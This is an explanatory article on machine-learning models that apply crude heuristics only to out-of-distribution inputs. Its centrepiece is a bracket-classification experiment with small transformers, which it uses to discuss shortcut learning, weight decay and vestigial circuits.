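# Heuristics that models use only on out-of-distribution inputs

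## What does it mean to use a heuristic only on novel inputs?

Developers train a machine-learning model on inputs paired with the right answers. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained model follows, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers and sometimes from its internals. The model may use different rules for different inputs. Some models correctly answer the kind of input they trained on but decide unfamiliar inputs by a crude rule that they don't use on familiar ones.

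A heuristic is a simple rule that uses a surface cue and is right often but not always. Suppose a program sorts photographs from a farm into "cow" and "not cow". Most of the cows stand on grass, while most of the goats, dogs and horses stand on concrete or straw. "If there is grass, answer cow" is then a decent heuristic, but it gives the wrong answer for a cow on straw or a goat on grass.

### Familiar and novel inputs

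Developers usually shuffle their examples and split them into training data, which the model learns from, and held-out data, which they keep back as a test. Both come from the same source, so a held-out photograph differs from the training photographs only as much as those differ from one another. Any input from that source is *in-distribution*, or familiar, whether or not the model trained on it. An *out-of-distribution*, or novel, input is of a kind that the source never or very rarely produces, such as a tapir or a cow on a beach.

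Researchers use "novel" more loosely than this, to mean at least three things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The mildest form of novelty is an unseen example of a familiar kind, such as another cow in another meadow. The definition above still counts this as familiar. But the difference between seen and unseen examples matters if the model has memorised, meaning that it fits particular training photographs using details specific to them, such as a fence post or a smudge on the lens, which don't help with new photographs.

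Inputs with an unfamiliar subject are further from the training data. For example, a language model may get an ordinarily worded question about a person who never appeared in its training text. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports a test of unfamiliar subjects on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The experimenters showed the classifiers microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. The classifiers spread the images of each across many unrelated labels, and their internal responses to pictures of the same concept varied far more than they did for familiar classes.

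Then there is a changed distribution, where every ingredient may be familiar and only the mixture or the range is new, as with the cow and the beach. *Tropical Attention* (2025) gives the formal version. Training examples come from a distribution $D_{tr}$, and the out-of-distribution risk of a model $h$ is its average loss under a different test distribution $D_{te}$:

$$R_{D_{te}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{te}}[\ell(h(x), y)]$$

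Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer $h(x)$ is from the right answer $y$. The test distribution might, for instance, contain longer sequences or larger numbers than the training data.

### Shortcut learning and its neighbours

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many known cases of models learning heuristics under the name "shortcuts". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual tests but fails under changed conditions. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily sorted held-out pictures of the same kind, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned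 their locations. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on held-out pictures of the same kind could not reveal which one the network had learned. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) still defines a shortcut this way, as a pattern that fits the training distribution but is unreliable on an unseen one.

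The star-and-moon network uses its heuristic on both familiar and rearranged pictures, though the heuristic happens to be right only on the familiar ones. To describe other cases, we can call a cue *decisive* on an input if changing the cue would change the model's output on that input. For example, grass is decisive for a photograph if replacing it with concrete would change the model's answer. A heuristic's cue can be decisive on familiar inputs, novel inputs, both, or neither.

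| | Decisive on novel inputs | Not decisive on novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisive on familiar inputs** | Ordinary shortcut learning. The classifier goes by grass everywhere. | A cue that stays behind. The classifier goes by a watermark that the farm's camera prints on cow pictures; other cameras print none, and there the animal's shape settles the answer. |
| **Not decisive on familiar inputs** | The subject here. The classifier tells the farm's cows from its goats by shape, but sorts tapirs by whether they stand on grass. | The heuristic plays no deciding part anywhere. |

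The two entries in the left-hand column are easy to confuse. Both classifiers call a tapir on grass a cow and a tapir on sand something else, so someone who tests only with tapirs can't tell them apart. People often use tests on novel inputs to infer what a model does on familiar ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommended out-of-distribution tests partly because held-out data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Inferring behaviour on familiar inputs from such tests gives the right answer for the first classifier but not for the second. This problem is relevant to much of the evidence about what models have learned.

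There is some direct evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree, though in the other direction. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking a phrase out of a passage. They ranked the models by their scores on five other datasets, and again by how much they relied on known shortcuts within SQuAD, such as choosing a phrase by its distance from words in the question. To measure that reliance, they split the held-out questions into those a given shortcut can solve and those it cannot, and compared each model's accuracy on the two parts.

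The two rankings should agree if novel datasets are a good guide to shortcut reliance. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.09 for NaturalQuestions and 0.25 for SearchQA, both novel datasets, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary held-out questions. Some other novel datasets did slightly better than the held-out questions, so novel datasets can be useful tests if they are chosen carefully. The low agreement was partly because the datasets share shortcuts, and a model can rely on a shared shortcut and still score well. A novel test may therefore miss a reliance that exists on familiar data. The pattern in the lower left of the table would produce the opposite mistake, where a novel test reveals a reliance that familiar data do not show.

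### When a heuristic cannot be the rule on familiar data

We can sometimes tell whether a model follows a heuristic on familiar inputs by counting errors. Suppose the farm holds back 1,000 photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of other animals, and that 480 of the cows and 100 of the other animals stand on grass. The grass rule mislabels the 20 cows that aren't on grass and the 100 other animals that are, 120 photographs in all. If the classifier mislabels only 10 photographs, it correctly labels at least 110 of those 120, and so disagrees with the grass rule on them.

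If the heuristic errs on a share $e$ of familiar inputs and the model errs on a smaller share $d$, they disagree on at least $e - d$ of them. Both can be wrong on at most $d$ of the inputs, because the model is wrong on only $d$. On the rest of the heuristic's mistakes the model is right, so their answers differ. Vigogna, Meanti and colleagues (2022) prove in *Multiclass learning with margin* that, for any number of classes, the gap between two classifiers' error rates is at most the share of inputs on which their answers differ.

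The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare image classifiers with human observers. Their usual measure, error consistency, is how much more often than chance two observers succeed and fail on the same images. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency can never be high when the two observers' accuracies are far apart.

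The clearest known case of the lower-left pattern passes this test by a wide margin. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to classify strings of brackets. On novel strings, some of the networks applied a heuristic that is wrong on about a quarter of familiar strings, though the networks themselves classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. With $e = 0.25$ and $d = 0.01$, network and heuristic must disagree on at least 24% of familiar strings.

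The bound shows that the model does not follow the heuristic throughout the familiar data, but the heuristic might still decide some familiar inputs. In the farm example, grass could cause all 10 of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier would then score 100% on the 880 photographs where the grass rule works and about 92% on the 120 where it does not. The splitting method of Štefánik and colleagues would detect this gap. "Not decisive on familiar inputs" therefore means that the heuristic does not decide most familiar inputs, though it may decide a few.

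If the heuristic never errs on familiar data, $e$ is zero and the bound gives no information. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines shortcuts this way, as rules simpler than the true one that agree with it on every input from the training domain. Accuracy on held-out data from that domain therefore can't show whether the model follows the shortcut or the true rule.

### Active cues and decisive cues

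A cue can influence a model without changing its answer. Suppose the farm classifier adds two numbers and answers "cow" when the total is above zero. The animal's shape contributes +6 for a clear cow and −6 for a clear goat, and the background contributes +2 for grass and −2 for anything else. These numbers are invented, but real classifiers also compare internal scores before they answer.

| Photograph | Shape | Background | Total | Answer | Total and answer with the other background |
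|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +6 | +2 | +8 | cow | +4, cow |
| Goat on grass | −6 | +2 | −4 | not cow | −8, not cow |
| Tapir on grass | −1 | +2 | +1 | cow | −3, not cow |
| Tapir on sand | −1 | −2 | −3 | not cow | +1, cow |

Grass shifts the total by 4 in every row, so it is always an *active* cue, meaning one that moves the model's internal score. On the cow and the goat it never changes the answer, because the shape term outweighs it. The tapir's shape doesn't much resemble either animal's, so the shape term is small and the background determines the answer.

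This classifier uses the same sum with the same weights for every input, including tapirs, and that sum produces both the sound behaviour and the crude one. So saying that a model "uses" a heuristic only on novel inputs can mean either that the heuristic is inactive on familiar inputs or that it is active there but always outweighed. The definition of the pattern covers both cases, and it is often impossible to tell which one applies from the model's answers alone.

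The kind of novelty also matters. A cow on a beach scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the classifier correctly labels it a cow. Someone who tested the classifier only with beaches would conclude that it had no grass heuristic.

### Looking inside: circuits, ablation and weight decay

To find out whether a cue is active, researchers examine a network's components. A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out one computation, such as detecting grass and adding its contribution to the score. *Ablation* means disabling a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, to see how the model's answer changes. Finding information about a cue inside a network is weaker evidence that the cue is active. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of networks, stress that researchers can often detect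 a concept in a model's internals even when the model's output doesn't depend on it.

Ablation can also mislead, because a component may have a backup that takes over when an experimenter disables it. An unchanged answer therefore does not prove that the component was unused. The effect of ablation also depends on the input. Li and colleagues flattened the attention patterns of their bracket networks, which control how the network combines information from different positions in a string. Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings but changed substantially on novel ones.

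A model may use the same mechanism on familiar and novel inputs even when the circuits extracted from them differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but a core shared by most of the word-frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. Connections found with one band of words also helped with the others. The method did detect a real difference in small networks built to use separate components for two rules, but on the copying task they found no reliable sign of separate mechanisms.

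*Weight decay* is a setting of the training procedure that bears on which circuits survive. It adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss $L$, so that training minimises

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $w$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. In the simplest form of training, with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ and then makes the correction that the examples call for. A weight that helps with the training examples gets its size back through the correction. A weight that does not help just shrinks. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001, it keeps about 37% of its size after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves for simple networks that weights attached to irrelevant parts of the input die away exponentially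 in this manner. Without weight decay this steady shrinkage is absent, and a circuit that has stopped being useful may stay.

Researchers dispute whether this is the main thing weight decay does in practice. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) concluded from experiments with image classifiers and language models that it helps by changing the course of training rather than by directly limiting complexity. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) also find effects on the course of training, including a slower rise in how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. So if a heuristic disappears when experimenters turn weight decay on, the penalty may have gradually removed its circuit, or training may have gone differently and never produced that circuit.

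## What is the clearest demonstrated case?

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues (first posted in July 2025 and since revised) is the clearest case because they built the data themselves and could work out the answer each candidate rule would give for every string. They mainly wanted to test whether a network's internals can be used to predict how it will treat novel inputs. They found the heuristic incidentally, in a group of networks that followed neither of the two rules the task was designed around.

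### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and answers True or False. Write $n$ for the length of the string, $o(j)$ for the number of opening brackets among its first $j$ symbols, and $c(j)$ for the number of closing brackets among them. The first rule, EQUAL-COUNT, answers True if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones:

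$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The second rule, NESTED, answers True if the counts are equal and, in addition, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point along the string:

$$o(n) = c(n) \quad\text{and}\quad o(j) \ge c(j) \ \text{ for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

NESTED is the usual rule for brackets in arithmetic or code, where a bracket must open before it closes. The string `(()())` satisfies both rules. The string `())(()` satisfies EQUAL-COUNT because it has three brackets of each kind, but it fails NESTED at the third symbol, where two brackets have closed and only one has opened.

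Every nested string has equal counts, so the two rules give different answers only for strings like `())(()`, which have equal counts but aren't nested. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training data. Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and are labeled True, and the rest satisfy neither and are labeled False. To make the False strings, the researchers picked each bracket at random and started again whenever the counts came out equal. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by following either rule, and every held-out string too, because those came from the same source.

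The novel strings are the ones the researchers had excluded. They form a *diagnostic test set*, a set of inputs built so that two candidate rules give different answers. All 1,000 strings are True under EQUAL-COUNT and False under NESTED.

These strings are novel only because the researchers removed them from the training data. If you choose 20 brackets by flipping a coin, about 16% of the time you get a string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't properly nested. Changing any single bracket in such a string makes the counts unequal, which gives you a kind of string the networks saw in training. The removed strings therefore had familiar symbols and familiar lengths, and only the combination was new.

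### The 270 networks

The networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer processes its input in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads let every position in the string draw on information from other positions. Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01, making 18 configurations. They trained 15 networks for each configuration by combining five random choices of starting weights with three random orders of the training data, for a total of 270 networks.

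All of these networks are very small, with about 53,000 weights in the one-layer networks and about 153,000 in the three-layer ones. Each network trained on 200,000 distinct strings, five times each. The strings were up to 40 brackets long, with lengths centred on 20.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on 1,000 held-out strings from the training distribution. The researchers removed duplicates before splitting the data, so no held-out string appeared in training and the networks could not have reached that score by memorising. By the usual standard of machine learning, they had all learned the task about equally well.

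### Three groups of answers on novel strings

The networks differed greatly on the novel strings. Li and colleagues score these answers by NESTED, so a network scores 100% if it answers False every time and 0% if it answers True every time. Scoring by NESTED is only a convention, since nothing in the training data makes it the right rule. A score of 0% means the network followed EQUAL-COUNT perfectly.

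The researchers then compared the networks' answers string by string and mapped the networks so that those with similar answers lay close together. The map showed two expected groups, one that answered True to nearly everything, as EQUAL-COUNT does, and one that mostly answered False, as NESTED does. It also showed a small third group whose networks gave almost identical answers and scored about 55%. These networks followed a rule that Li and colleagues call FIRST-SYMBOL, which answers True if the string begins with an opening bracket and False if it begins with a closing one.

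The following strings show how the three rules compare.

| String | Kind | EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED | FIRST-SYMBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | familiar, labelled True | True | True | True |
| `(()(()` | familiar, labelled False | False | False | True |
| `))()()` | familiar, labelled False | False | False | False |
| `())(()` | novel | True | False | True |
| `)(()()` | novel | True | False | False |

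Li and colleagues give inconsistent sizes for the third group, counting 12 networks in one passage and reporting 15.6% of the one-layer networks in another, which would be 14 of 90. All of them are one-layer networks trained without weight decay. There were 30 such networks, so on either count the heuristic appeared in slightly less than half of them.

A score of 55% would be poor evidence for FIRST-SYMBOL on its own, since a network that guessed would score about 50% and a quite different rule might also score near 55%. The stronger evidence comes from the networks' individual answers, which showed that one-layer networks scoring between 54% and 56% were almost always going by the first symbol. Some two- and three-layer networks passed through the same range of scores during training without using that rule.

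Li and colleagues take the grouping as evidence that networks follow one rule or another, with no continuum in between. That seems right for the one-layer networks, but the deeper ones group less clearly. Sixty-six of the 270 networks followed EQUAL-COUNT perfectly on the novel strings, while only three followed NESTED perfectly. Another 25 scored 90% or more, which is close to NESTED but still allows for up to a hundred strings judged differently. Only 53% of the networks had settled at a score below 20% or above 80% by late in training. The FIRST-SYMBOL group is much too small to account for the rest.

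### Why these networks cannot be using FIRST-SYMBOL alone on familiar strings

FIRST-SYMBOL would score about 75% on familiar data. Of the 1,000 held-out strings, 500 are labeled True. These are all nested, and a nested string has to begin with an opening bracket, so FIRST-SYMBOL would get all of them right. The other 500 are labeled False and are random strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. About half of them begin with a closing bracket, and FIRST-SYMBOL would get only those right.

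The minimum disagreement of 24% worked out earlier follows from this score. The disagreements fall almost entirely on the 250 False strings that begin with an opening bracket, such as `(()(()`. A network with 99% accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes on the held-out set. Even if all 10 were on these strings, the network would answer the other 240, or 96%, correctly. So the heuristic is unlikely to decide the network's answer on a substantial minority of the familiar strings where it gives the wrong answer.

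The 55% on novel strings also follows from counting. Take strings with $k$ opening and $k$ closing brackets. There are $\binom{2k}{k}$ of them, and a standard result in combinatorics is that exactly $1/(k+1)$ of them are nested. The remaining share, $k/(k+1)$, is the kind in the novel test set. By symmetry, half of all the equal-count strings begin with a closing bracket, and none of those are nested, so every one of them belongs to the novel kind. The share of novel strings that begin with a closing bracket is therefore

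$$\frac{1/2}{k/(k+1)} = \frac{k+1}{2k}$$

With $k = 2$ you can check this by hand. There are six strings with two opening and two closing brackets. Two are correctly nested, `(())` and `()()`. The other four are `())(`, `)(()`, `)()(` and `))((`, and three of these begin with a closing bracket, which matches the formula's 3/4.

The typical string in the experiment has 20 brackets, so $k = 10$ and the formula predicts that 11/20, or 55%, of strings begin with a closing bracket. Li and colleagues report around 55% for their novel strings. FIRST-SYMBOL answers False, which counts as correct, to exactly the strings that begin with a closing bracket.

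The formula also predicts that a network following FIRST-SYMBOL will score 60% on novel strings of 10 brackets and 52.5% on those of 40, even though it applies the same rule to both. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that long strings are harder for the network.

### One rule or two?

Li and colleagues say that these networks don't apply FIRST-SYMBOL to familiar data, because they would score badly if they did. But the scores show only that the networks don't apply it *alone*. The networks could be using a single rule that gives True if the counts are equal and the first bracket is an opening one. This rule is always right on familiar strings, because every familiar string with equal counts is nested and so begins with an opening bracket. The second condition therefore never changes the answer there. The novel strings all have equal counts, so for them the answer depends only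 on the first bracket.

A network that applied the combined rule to every string would give the same answers on both sets as one that counted brackets on familiar strings and switched to FIRST-SYMBOL on novel ones, so the answers alone can't distinguish them. The same problem arose with the farm classifier that always gave grass a little weight.

The novel test set can't distinguish between these accounts because all of its strings have equal counts. A string of twenty opening brackets could, and it is rare enough to call novel, since it would come up about once in a million random draws. A network that falls back on FIRST-SYMBOL whenever a string is unfamiliar should answer True, while a network that uses the combined rule should answer False.

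The experiment shows that the first symbol is decisive on this set of novel strings but on almost none of the familiar ones. It doesn't show whether the networks contain a separate heuristic that takes over on the novel strings. Li and colleagues suspect the heuristic is left over from early training, partly because it appears only without weight decay.

### Depth and chance

The number of layers strongly affected which rule the networks learned, with the preference for NESTED rising from one layer to two and falling at three. One-layer networks learned either EQUAL-COUNT or FIRST-SYMBOL, never NESTED. Of the 66 networks that followed EQUAL-COUNT perfectly, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. Two-layer networks leaned towards NESTED, and their scores on the novel strings clustered around 90%. Three-layer networks varied the most. Their largest cluster, of 20 networks, was at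 the EQUAL-COUNT end, but 13 others scored 90% or more.

One layer is too few, plausibly because NESTED takes two steps. The network needs to compute a running count at each position and then check all of those counts together, but a one-layer transformer can combine information across positions only once. EQUAL-COUNT needs a single overall tally, and FIRST-SYMBOL needs only one position.

The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference. Weight decay did, pushing one- and three-layer networks towards EQUAL-COUNT but two-layer networks towards NESTED. This makes it hard to argue that one rule is simpler and that weight decay steers training towards it.

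The type of network mattered too. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the novel strings, so none learned EQUAL-COUNT. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, a 2024 workshop paper, describes the same contrast in a task with a counting rule and a hierarchical rule, where the LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule and the transformers varied. It looks like an early account of the same project, so it probably isn't an independent replication. The LSTMs were also larger than the transformers, with around 250,000 weights, so size may explain part of the difference.

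Li and colleagues also tested the effect of chance by comparing networks that differed only in their random starting weights or only in the order in which they saw the training data. Either change often moved the score on novel strings by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest gaps were above 90 points. Two networks with the same design, the same training strings and near-perfect scores on familiar data could therefore give opposite answers to almost every novel string. The two sources of randomness mattered about equally.

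The 30 one-layer networks without weight decay differed only in their number of heads and random seeds, but some learned the FIRST-SYMBOL heuristic while others learned EQUAL-COUNT. A researcher who had trained only one of these networks could easily have missed the heuristic, or could have taken it for a general property of small transformers.

### How far the case reaches

The networks are tiny, and the heuristic appeared only in the smallest of them. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they found may apply less to large models, where random variation may matter less. The task's artificial design also makes the heuristic easier to detect. Once the counts are known, the first symbol never matters in the familiar strings but always matters in the novel ones, a clean split that is rare in real data.

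The evidence about training is also limited. The researchers recorded scores throughout training but saved the networks at only five points, so they could check answers to individual strings only at those points. Most one-layer networks seem to have passed through a FIRST-SYMBOL phase, but between the saved points the only sign of it is a score near 55%, which another heuristic could also produce.

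In the revised paper, Li and colleagues added a second task that is closer to ordinary language. More than 70 transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million weights, learned to turn English statements into yes/no questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" This question can be produced by a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. These were always the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in the novel sentences. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

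All of these networks had perfect accuracy on held-out familiar sentences, and on novel sentences they fell into two groups, one for each rule. Li and colleagues report no third group comparable to the FIRST-SYMBOL networks. These networks were also trained without weight decay, so its absence isn't enough to produce such a group. But they had six layers, and in the bracket task the heuristic appeared only in one-layer networks, so the result is weak evidence about how common the pattern is.

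The networks that followed the linear rule, itself a crude surface rule, are not clearly further examples, because the rule never makes a mistake on the familiar sentences. They may be using it on every input, which would be ordinary shortcut learning.

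## Why would a heuristic decide novel inputs but not familiar ones?

Li and colleagues suggest that FIRST-SYMBOL comes from a *vestigial circuit*, meaning one that was useful early in training and is still there at the end, though the network no longer needs it for familiar inputs. A simpler explanation is that the networks follow a single rule on all inputs and have no leftover circuit. The published evidence fits both explanations.

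### The leftover hypothesis

The hypothesis is that the network eventually learns to suppress the FIRST-SYMBOL circuit on familiar strings but not on novel ones. A network could plausibly learn to check the first symbol before it learns to count, because this check uses only one position and gives the right answer on about 75% of familiar strings. Once the network can count, the first-symbol cue would interfere only on False strings that begin with an opening bracket, and training would push the network to suppress it there. But the training data contain no strings that have equal counts without being nested, so training would not push the network to suppress the cue on those strings.

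If this is right, weight decay should remove the heuristic by wearing down the idle circuit. Consistent with this, all 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up following EQUAL-COUNT. Of the 30 trained without it, 18 ended up following FIRST-SYMBOL, according to Li and colleagues' revised paper, though their earlier figures implied 12 or 14.

Their other evidence is that most one-layer networks, including many that ended with EQUAL-COUNT, went through a period in training when their score on novel strings was close to the 55% that FIRST-SYMBOL produces. Li and colleagues take this to mean that many networks learn FIRST-SYMBOL and some never lose it.

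### Leftover circuits in other networks

The hypothesis builds on earlier experiments in which weight decay removed part of a network. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number such as 97. In their main example, they trained on half of all possible pairs and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorized the random answers and still gave the right answer to almost every pair it hadn't seen.

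Separate groups of neurons memorised the random answers and computed the remainder. Some neurons had weights that rose and fell in a regular wave, which is how these networks compute the remainder, while others had no such pattern. When Doshi and colleagues removed neurons starting with the least regular ones, the network lost the random answers but still did well on everything else. When they started with the most regular ones, accuracy on unseen pairs fell but the network still gave the random answers it had memorised. With enough weight decay, hardly any memorising neurons were left at the end of training. Those networks first fitted all the training data and later unlearned the random answers, so their training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65%.

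This shows that a network can contain two separable mechanisms and that weight decay can remove one. But the memorising neurons were still producing answers that lowered the training loss, so they weren't vestigial. They also weren't silent on one kind of input and active on another, as the FIRST-SYMBOL circuit would have to be. Doshi and colleagues did find that adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, suppressed the memorising neurons without removing them. However, it scales a neuron by the same learned factor on every input, so it wouldn't explain a cue that is suppressed only on familiar strings.

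*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes a similar sequence in networks that learn the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. The total size of the weights peaks when the network has finished memorising the training data. It then falls as the network moves to a general solution, which fits the same data with smaller weights.

More recent work suggests that weight decay matters more for cleaning up a network than for teaching it the rule. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), a network that had already learned a bracket task was trained further under different weight-decay settings. Accuracy fell by only 0.009 when weight decay was removed completely. The paper concludes that weight decay compresses the network after it has learned the rule, and that the rule survives without further compression. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026)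 reports that a two-layer network learned to add remainders without any weight decay when trained on 80% of the pairs. It gives weight decay a supporting role, mainly stabilising and simplifying what the network has learned. Both results are compatible with the leftover hypothesis, which needs weight decay only for the clean-up.

There is less evidence from language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay steadily narrowed the gap between a model's loss on held-out text and its loss on training text. This means the models fitted the details of their training text less closely, but it doesn't show whether they also lost old heuristics.

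Components of language models change roles during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, which have saved copies from many points in training. In one task, the models completed sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Attention heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", appeared at about the time the models learned this task. Later the heads showed this behaviour less strongly, but performance did not drop. In another task, the models chose the right name to end a sentence, and individual heads changed while the overall method stayed the same. All four tasks in the study use ordinary sentences, so the results don't show whether a component that has weakened still affects answers to unusual ones.

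### One rule instead of two

The leftover hypothesis needs two mechanisms and a way to suppress one of them on familiar strings. The combined rule, which answers True if the counts are equal *and* the first bracket is an opening one, needs neither. It follows from the definitions that Li and colleagues give, but they don't consider it in the paper or its appendices. They come closest when they remark that the FIRST-SYMBOL networks must have other subroutines, which work on familiar strings but are dominated by FIRST-SYMBOL on novel ones.

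A network could implement the combined rule by adding up evidence, much as the farm classifier did with shape and grass. Let $F$ be 1 if the first bracket is an opening one and 0 if it is a closing one. Let $D$ be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Suppose the network computes

$$\text{score} = -1 + 2F - 2|D|$$

and answers True if the score is above zero. The numbers are invented. The size of $D$ is 0 when the counts are equal and at least 1 when they aren't. There are four kinds of string.

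| Kind of string | Examples | $F$ | Size of $D$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts, opening bracket first | `(()())` (familiar), `())(()` (novel) | 1 | 0 | +1 | True |
| Equal counts, closing bracket first | `)(()()` (novel) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |
| Unequal counts, opening bracket first | `(()(()` (familiar) | 1 | 2 | −3 | False |
| Unequal counts, closing bracket first | `))()()` (familiar) | 0 | 2 | −5 | False |

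The examples in the last two rows have a difference of 2. A difference of 1, which is possible in strings of odd length, gives scores of −1 and −3, so the answer is still False. Larger differences make the score more negative. The sum therefore classifies every familiar string correctly and gives the same answer as FIRST-SYMBOL on every novel string in the test set.

The first symbol is worth 2 points in every row. If the counts are unequal, the penalty is at least 2 points, which keeps the score below zero whichever bracket comes first. If the counts are equal, there is no penalty, and the first symbol determines the answer. So the cue affects the score of every string but decides the answer only when the counts are equal, and the network doesn't have to detect that a string is novel.

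This means the first symbol also matters for familiar True strings. Swapping the first and last brackets of `(()())` gives `)()()(`, which has the same counts but a score of −1, so the answer changes to False. But the new string is novel, so a test that uses only familiar strings would never reveal this. The high accuracy on familiar strings does rule out the possibility that the first symbol regularly overrides the counts on False strings.

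### Why training doesn't correct the cue

The same sum with adjustable weights shows what the training data leave open. Write it as

$$\text{score} = b + aF - c|D|$$

where $b$ is a starting value, $a$ is the weight on the first symbol, and $c$ is the weight on the difference in counts, with $a$ and $c$ at least zero. The network classifies every familiar string correctly if

$$b + a > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b + a - c < 0$$

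The first condition covers the nested strings. The second covers False strings that begin with an opening bracket and whose counts differ by only 1, which are the hardest False strings to get right.

Neither condition determines whether $b$ is positive or negative. But $b$ is the score of a string that has equal counts and begins with a closing bracket, so its sign determines how the network treats more than half of the novel strings. The network follows EQUAL-COUNT if $b = 1$, $a = 0$ and $c = 2$, and the combined rule if $b = -1$, $a = 2$ and $c = 2$. Both versions classify every familiar string correctly, so more familiar data wouldn't show which one a network had learned.

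We should expect a network to put some weight on the first symbol, since all the True strings begin with an opening bracket and only about half of the False ones do. Early in training, the examples therefore tend to push $a$ up. Once the network answers the familiar strings correctly and confidently, they produce almost no further correction, and $a$ stays roughly where it is. To push $b$ above zero directly, the training data would have to include strings like `)(()()` with the label True, and Li and colleagues removed all of those.

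### What the weight-decay result shows

Weight decay should favour EQUAL-COUNT even if there is no leftover circuit to remove. Suppose the score has to be at least +1 on every familiar True string and at most −1 on every familiar False one. The weights that achieve this with the smallest sum of squares are $b = \tfrac12$, $a = \tfrac12$ and $c = 2$. Since $b$ is above zero, a network with these weights answers True to every string with equal counts. Their sum of squares is 4.5, compared with 9 for the version in the table. A real network has tens of thousands of weights, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the absence of FIRST-SYMBOL under weight decay is consistent with both a leftover circuit and a single rule with an unnecessary condition.

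Weight decay also seems too weak to have slowly worn away an idle circuit. Li and colleagues trained each network on one million strings, counting repeats, with a step size of 0.0001. Even if the network took a separate step for every string, the simple form of weight decay would leave an idle weight at about 90% of its original size by the end of training at the 0.001 setting, and about 37% at the 0.01 setting. Training normally processes strings in batches, which means fewer steps and less shrinkage. Yet the heuristic was absent from all the one-layer networks at both settings.

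The penalty may have acted faster than this. Some training procedures rescale each correction, and if they rescale the penalty along with it, a weight that the examples barely affect can shrink much more quickly. Or weight decay may have changed the course of training, as D'Angelo and colleagues concluded it does in image classifiers and language models. A small shift would be enough to move $b$ from just below zero to just above it.

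Researchers could learn more by changing when they apply weight decay. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports such an experiment on transformers that could either memorise or learn a general rule. Training lasted 20,000 steps, and the experimenters applied weight decay during only 5,000 of them. Applying it during the first 5,000 steps left accuracy on novel inputs at about 15%, the same as with no weight decay. Applying it between steps 5,000 and 10,000 raised accuracy to about 93%, similar to the 91% from a weaker penalty applied throughout. Each of these averages comes from only three runs.

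The equivalent experiment for the bracket networks would turn on weight decay only after a network has settled on FIRST-SYMBOL. If the heuristic then faded, that would show that weight decay can remove it as well as prevent it from forming. But it might fade because a leftover circuit shrank or because $b$ rose above zero, so the experiment wouldn't show which account was right.

### What the checkpoints show

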